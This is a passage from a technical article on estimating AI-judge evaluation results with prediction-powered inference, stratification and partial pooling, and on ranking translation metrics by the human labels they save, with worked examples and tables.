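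Fisch and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When a judge had different biases in two equal slices, PPI++ was barely better than using the human labels alone, and the stratified version was much better than both. When the slices were alike, stratifying made no difference.

They also tested the method on ratings of summaries, answers to questions and images of galaxies. On all three, they report intervals up to 10 percentage points narrower than PPI++'s, relative to the width from labels alone. PPI++ reduced the width by 10% for summaries, 20% for questions and 25% for galaxies, and their method reduced it by 20%, 30% and 35%. They also report that 300 labelled summaries gave the precision of about 600. A 20% reduction in width would give the precision of only about 470, so the two figures for summaries probably come from different sample sizes or ways of allocating labels.

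These tests divided the data into ten bands of the judge's own scores, not into domains. Correcting each band separately works much like fitting a calibration curve. The experiments are therefore good evidence that stratifying can make an estimate of the overall average more precise, but they do not include an estimate for any domain.

### Where to spend the labels

The overall interval is narrowest when the number of labels in each slice is proportional to w × s, where s is the standard deviation of human − λ × judge in that slice. Large slices therefore get more labels, as do slices where the judge's errors vary most. If the judge is always 0.2 too generous, a few labels are enough to measure the error.

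Suppose 80% of a company's traffic is coding, where s is 0.1, and 20% is writing, where s is 0.4. The company can afford 200 labels and has so many unlabelled answers that the judge's averages are practically exact. The table gives 95% margins of error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Aim | Coding labels | Writing labels | Overall margin | Coding margin | Writing margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the traffic | 160 | 40 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.124 |
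| Best overall estimate | 100 | 100 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.078 |
| Equal precision by slice | 12 | 188 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The allocation of human labels that is best for the overall average gives writing a margin of error more than three times as wide as the overall margin. The overall interval is still valid because writing counts for only a fifth of the average. But a company that wants to know how good the writing is needs a different allocation and has to accept a less precise overall figure.

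The evaluator has to estimate s before collecting the labels. Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's stated probabilities, assuming that errors vary more in slices where the judge is less certain. Their shortcut for pass-or-fail labels is wrong when λ is 1, because it computes the variance of the human scores instead of the variance of the differences. This probably mattered little in their tests, where the judge's scores hardly varied within a band, but it could lead an evaluator to divide labels poorly between domains.

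The method also works poorly if the judge is overconfident in a slice, because that slice then gets too few labels. On votes between two chatbots, where the judge's probabilities were poorly calibrated, allocating labels this way became less effective as the number of labels grew. Bad allocation widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. A small pilot sample of human labels in each slice would be a safer basis for allocation.

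The usual intervals also rely on large samples, which very small slices don't provide. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) simulated comparisons of two equally good systems with 20 labelled inputs. A PPI test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so 7% to 12% of the time, mainly because 20 labels were too few to estimate the variances and λ. The false alarm rate stayed close to 5% with a permutation test, which repeats the calculation after randomly flipping the signs of the differences.

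### Partial pooling

PPI leaves each slice to rely on its own labels, so its variance there still falls only in proportion to their number. Partial pooling also uses the other slices. The standard version, the Fay–Herriot model, dates from 1979, when statisticians needed income estimates for small places. In its simplest form:

slice estimate = γ × the slice's own estimate + (1 − γ) × common average

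γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here σ² is the variance of the true slice averages around the common average, and d is the sampling variance of the slice's own estimate. A noisy slice has a large d and a small γ, so the model pulls its estimate strongly towards the common average.

Suppose the common average is 0.80, the true slice averages have a standard deviation of 0.05, and human raters pass 60% of the 40 answers they label in one slice. Then d is 0.24 / 40 = 0.006, γ is 0.29 and the estimate is 0.74. With 400 labels and the same pass rate, γ would be 0.81 and the estimate 0.64.

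Pulling the estimate up is sensible for most slices, since one that looks this bad on 40 labels probably scored low partly by chance. But if the slice's true value is 0.60, the model hides a serious failure. Its 95% interval, from 0.66 to 0.82, excludes the true value, while the interval from the slice's labels alone, from 0.45 to 0.75, includes it. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) criticises the usual models because a single variance controls how strongly they pull every group towards the centre. If 19 ordinary slices make σ small, the model pulls in the one exceptional slice as strongly as an ordinary slice with equally noisy data.

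A prediction for each slice is a better target than the common average. Kawano and colleagues first apply tuned PPI in each slice, then draw the result towards a prediction based on the slice's characteristics. They tested this on phi-4, a language model whose accuracy on 34 types of task was already known. They sampled 932 of 9,324 questions, about 27 for each type, and repeated this 100 times. In place of an AI judge, they used either an earlier model's record on the same questions or the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. The table gives the typical error in a task type's estimated accuracy.

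| Method | Record of a maths model (r = 0.31) | Record of a small general model (r = 0.33) | Share of earlier models correct (r = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| PPI | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.074 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| Tuned PPI with partial pooling | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| Same, also pooling within each benchmark | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.059 |

With a weak predictor, ordinary PPI was clearly worse than ignoring the predictor. The best combination cut the error by 28%, about as much as nearly doubling the number of labels would. Most of the gain came from the predictions. Pooling towards a plain common average barely helped, presumably because the task types differed so much. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) reports a related result for small surveys, where simulated respondents gave worse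 estimates than partial pooling when used directly, but not when used as extra information for a model.

A second test used 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100, divided into 63 combinations of model and conversation type. Scores from the judge, GPT-5-nano, had a correlation of 0.40 with user ratings on single responses and 0.93 on the averages of the 63 groups. With 6,837 labels, adding the judge through tuned PPI reduced the error only from 2.51 to 2.42 points. A correlation of about 0.26 within groups would produce that reduction, so part of the 0.40 came from differences between groups. Adding response length and other conversation features, together with partial pooling, reduced the error to 1.53 points. In the quarter of groups with the least data, the average interval width fell from 15 points to 7.

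If the judge is too generous in one language, using its average there as the target biases the estimate upwards, especially when that language has few human labels. Li and Ignatiadis also pull estimates towards the predictions, but they set the strength of the pull to minimise the expected squared error over all the problems together. This guards against a predictor that is poor everywhere, but less well against one that fails in a single slice.

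Checks on the finished estimates can miss the same failure. Kawano and colleagues choose between methods by fitting each one to four fifths of the labels, measuring its error on the rest, and subtracting the part due to noise in those held-out labels. The error they reported for the chosen method averaged 1.07 times its true error, compared with 4 times without the subtraction. But this measure weights each group by its traffic, so a bad estimate for a rare group hardly affects it.

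Their figures for interval coverage are averages too. In the phi-4 test, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time, averaged across the 34 task types. If the intervals for one type always missed, the average would drop by only about 3 points. It is safer to publish each slice's own estimate and number of labels beside the pooled estimate, and to collect new labels where the two estimates disagree.

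### When the labelled answers differ from the rest

PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same, apart from chance, on labelled and unlabelled answers. Suppose a company's traffic is half coding and half writing, but 80% of its labelled answers are coding. PPI would then subtract 0.8 × 0.16 − 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.106 from the invented judge's average, when the right correction is 0.025. The estimate would be about 0.08 too low, and more labels with the same mix would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The stratified version removes this error because it weights each domain by its share of the traffic.

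Stratifying does not help if the labelled answers within a slice are unrepresentative, for example because people mainly reviewed answers that drew complaints. Kawano and colleagues simulated this with the chatbot ratings by making responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to enter the labelled sample. The estimates stayed biased as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less often than they should. PPI doesn't fix this, because the judge's errors in the sample are also unrepresentative. Partial pooling doesn't fix it either, and *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that it does not by itself address confounding or a wrong model.

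Kawano and colleagues therefore recommend a probability sample, in which every answer has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances can differ, so an evaluator can label more answers from rare slices and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

The judge, including its prompt, also has to stay the same. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the examples in the judge's prompt. A surplus of "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, while an equal surplus of "no" examples left the judge close to the human consensus. A correction measured with one set of examples could be badly wrong for another. The paper recommends balancing the examples, averaging over at least four sets of them and checking the judge against people on each kind of data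 it will score.

### Ranking metrics by the labels they save

If people will label some answers anyway, the best judge is the one that saves the most labels. Gao and colleagues propose ranking translation metrics this way. For each pair of translation systems, they take the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores on every source sentence, then square the correlation between the two lists. The average over all pairs is the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR). With a ratio of 0.4, tuned PPI needs about 40% fewer labels than human evaluation alone to compare two systems with the same precision.

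The table compares this ratio with other correlations for five of the 31 metrics on English–German translations from WMT in 2022.

| Metric | Labels saved | Correlation of system averages | Grouped by source sentence | Grouped by system | Correlation of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-XL | 15.5% (1st) | 0.94 (5th) | 0.46 (2nd) | 0.54 (2nd) | 0.44 (2nd) |
| COMET-20 | 9.1% (10th) | 0.96 (3rd) | 0.37 (9th) | 0.40 (11th) | 0.34 (10th) |
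| COMET-QE | 6.6% (14th) | 0.68 (28th) | 0.27 (19th) | 0.42 (9th) | 0.28 (14th) |
| BLEU | 1.3% (30th) | 0.69 (27th) | 0.20 (28th) | 0.20 (27th) | 0.13 (30th) |
| REUSE | 0.8% (31st) | −0.65 (31st) | −0.10 (31st) | 0.06 (31st) | −0.07 (31st) |

Even the best metric saves less than a sixth of the labels. A high correlation between system averages helps little, because PPI already gets those averages right from the human labels. To save more labels, PPI needs a metric that predicts which sentences one system translates better than the other, and by how much. COMET-QE looks better when grouped by system than on the saving ratio, which suggests that it is better at finding difficult sentences than at distinguishing between two translations of the same sentence.

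The rankings are closest to those from DiIanni and Deutsch's correlation of differences, which uses the same differences but pools all pairs of systems into one list. PPSR treats each pair separately, so it doesn't change if a metric gives one system a constant bonus. This is appropriate for PPI, which removes the bonus, but it makes PPSR a poor guide for anyone who plans to use a metric without human labels. Squaring also discards the sign, so a metric that reliably ranks translations backwards can score well. For GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, 95% intervals from its scores alone contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time, compared with close to 95% of the time with PPI.

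To check PPSR against real savings, Gao and colleagues counted how many labels each metric saved in reaching an 80% chance of detecting a true difference. Across metrics, these savings correlated with PPSR at between 0.86 and 0.99 on six data sets. PPSR also separated more pairs of metrics than the usual system-level statistics. On the English–German data, 412 of 465 pairs differed significantly under PPSR, compared with 355 under the correlation of system averages, though grouping by source sentence separated 421.

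Having people rate both systems on the same sentences is simpler than using any of these metrics, and it saved more labels. On the English–German data, rating the systems on different sentences increased the variance of the human comparison by an average of 128%. Using the same sentences therefore cuts the labels needed by roughly half, whereas the best metric cuts them by 15.5%.
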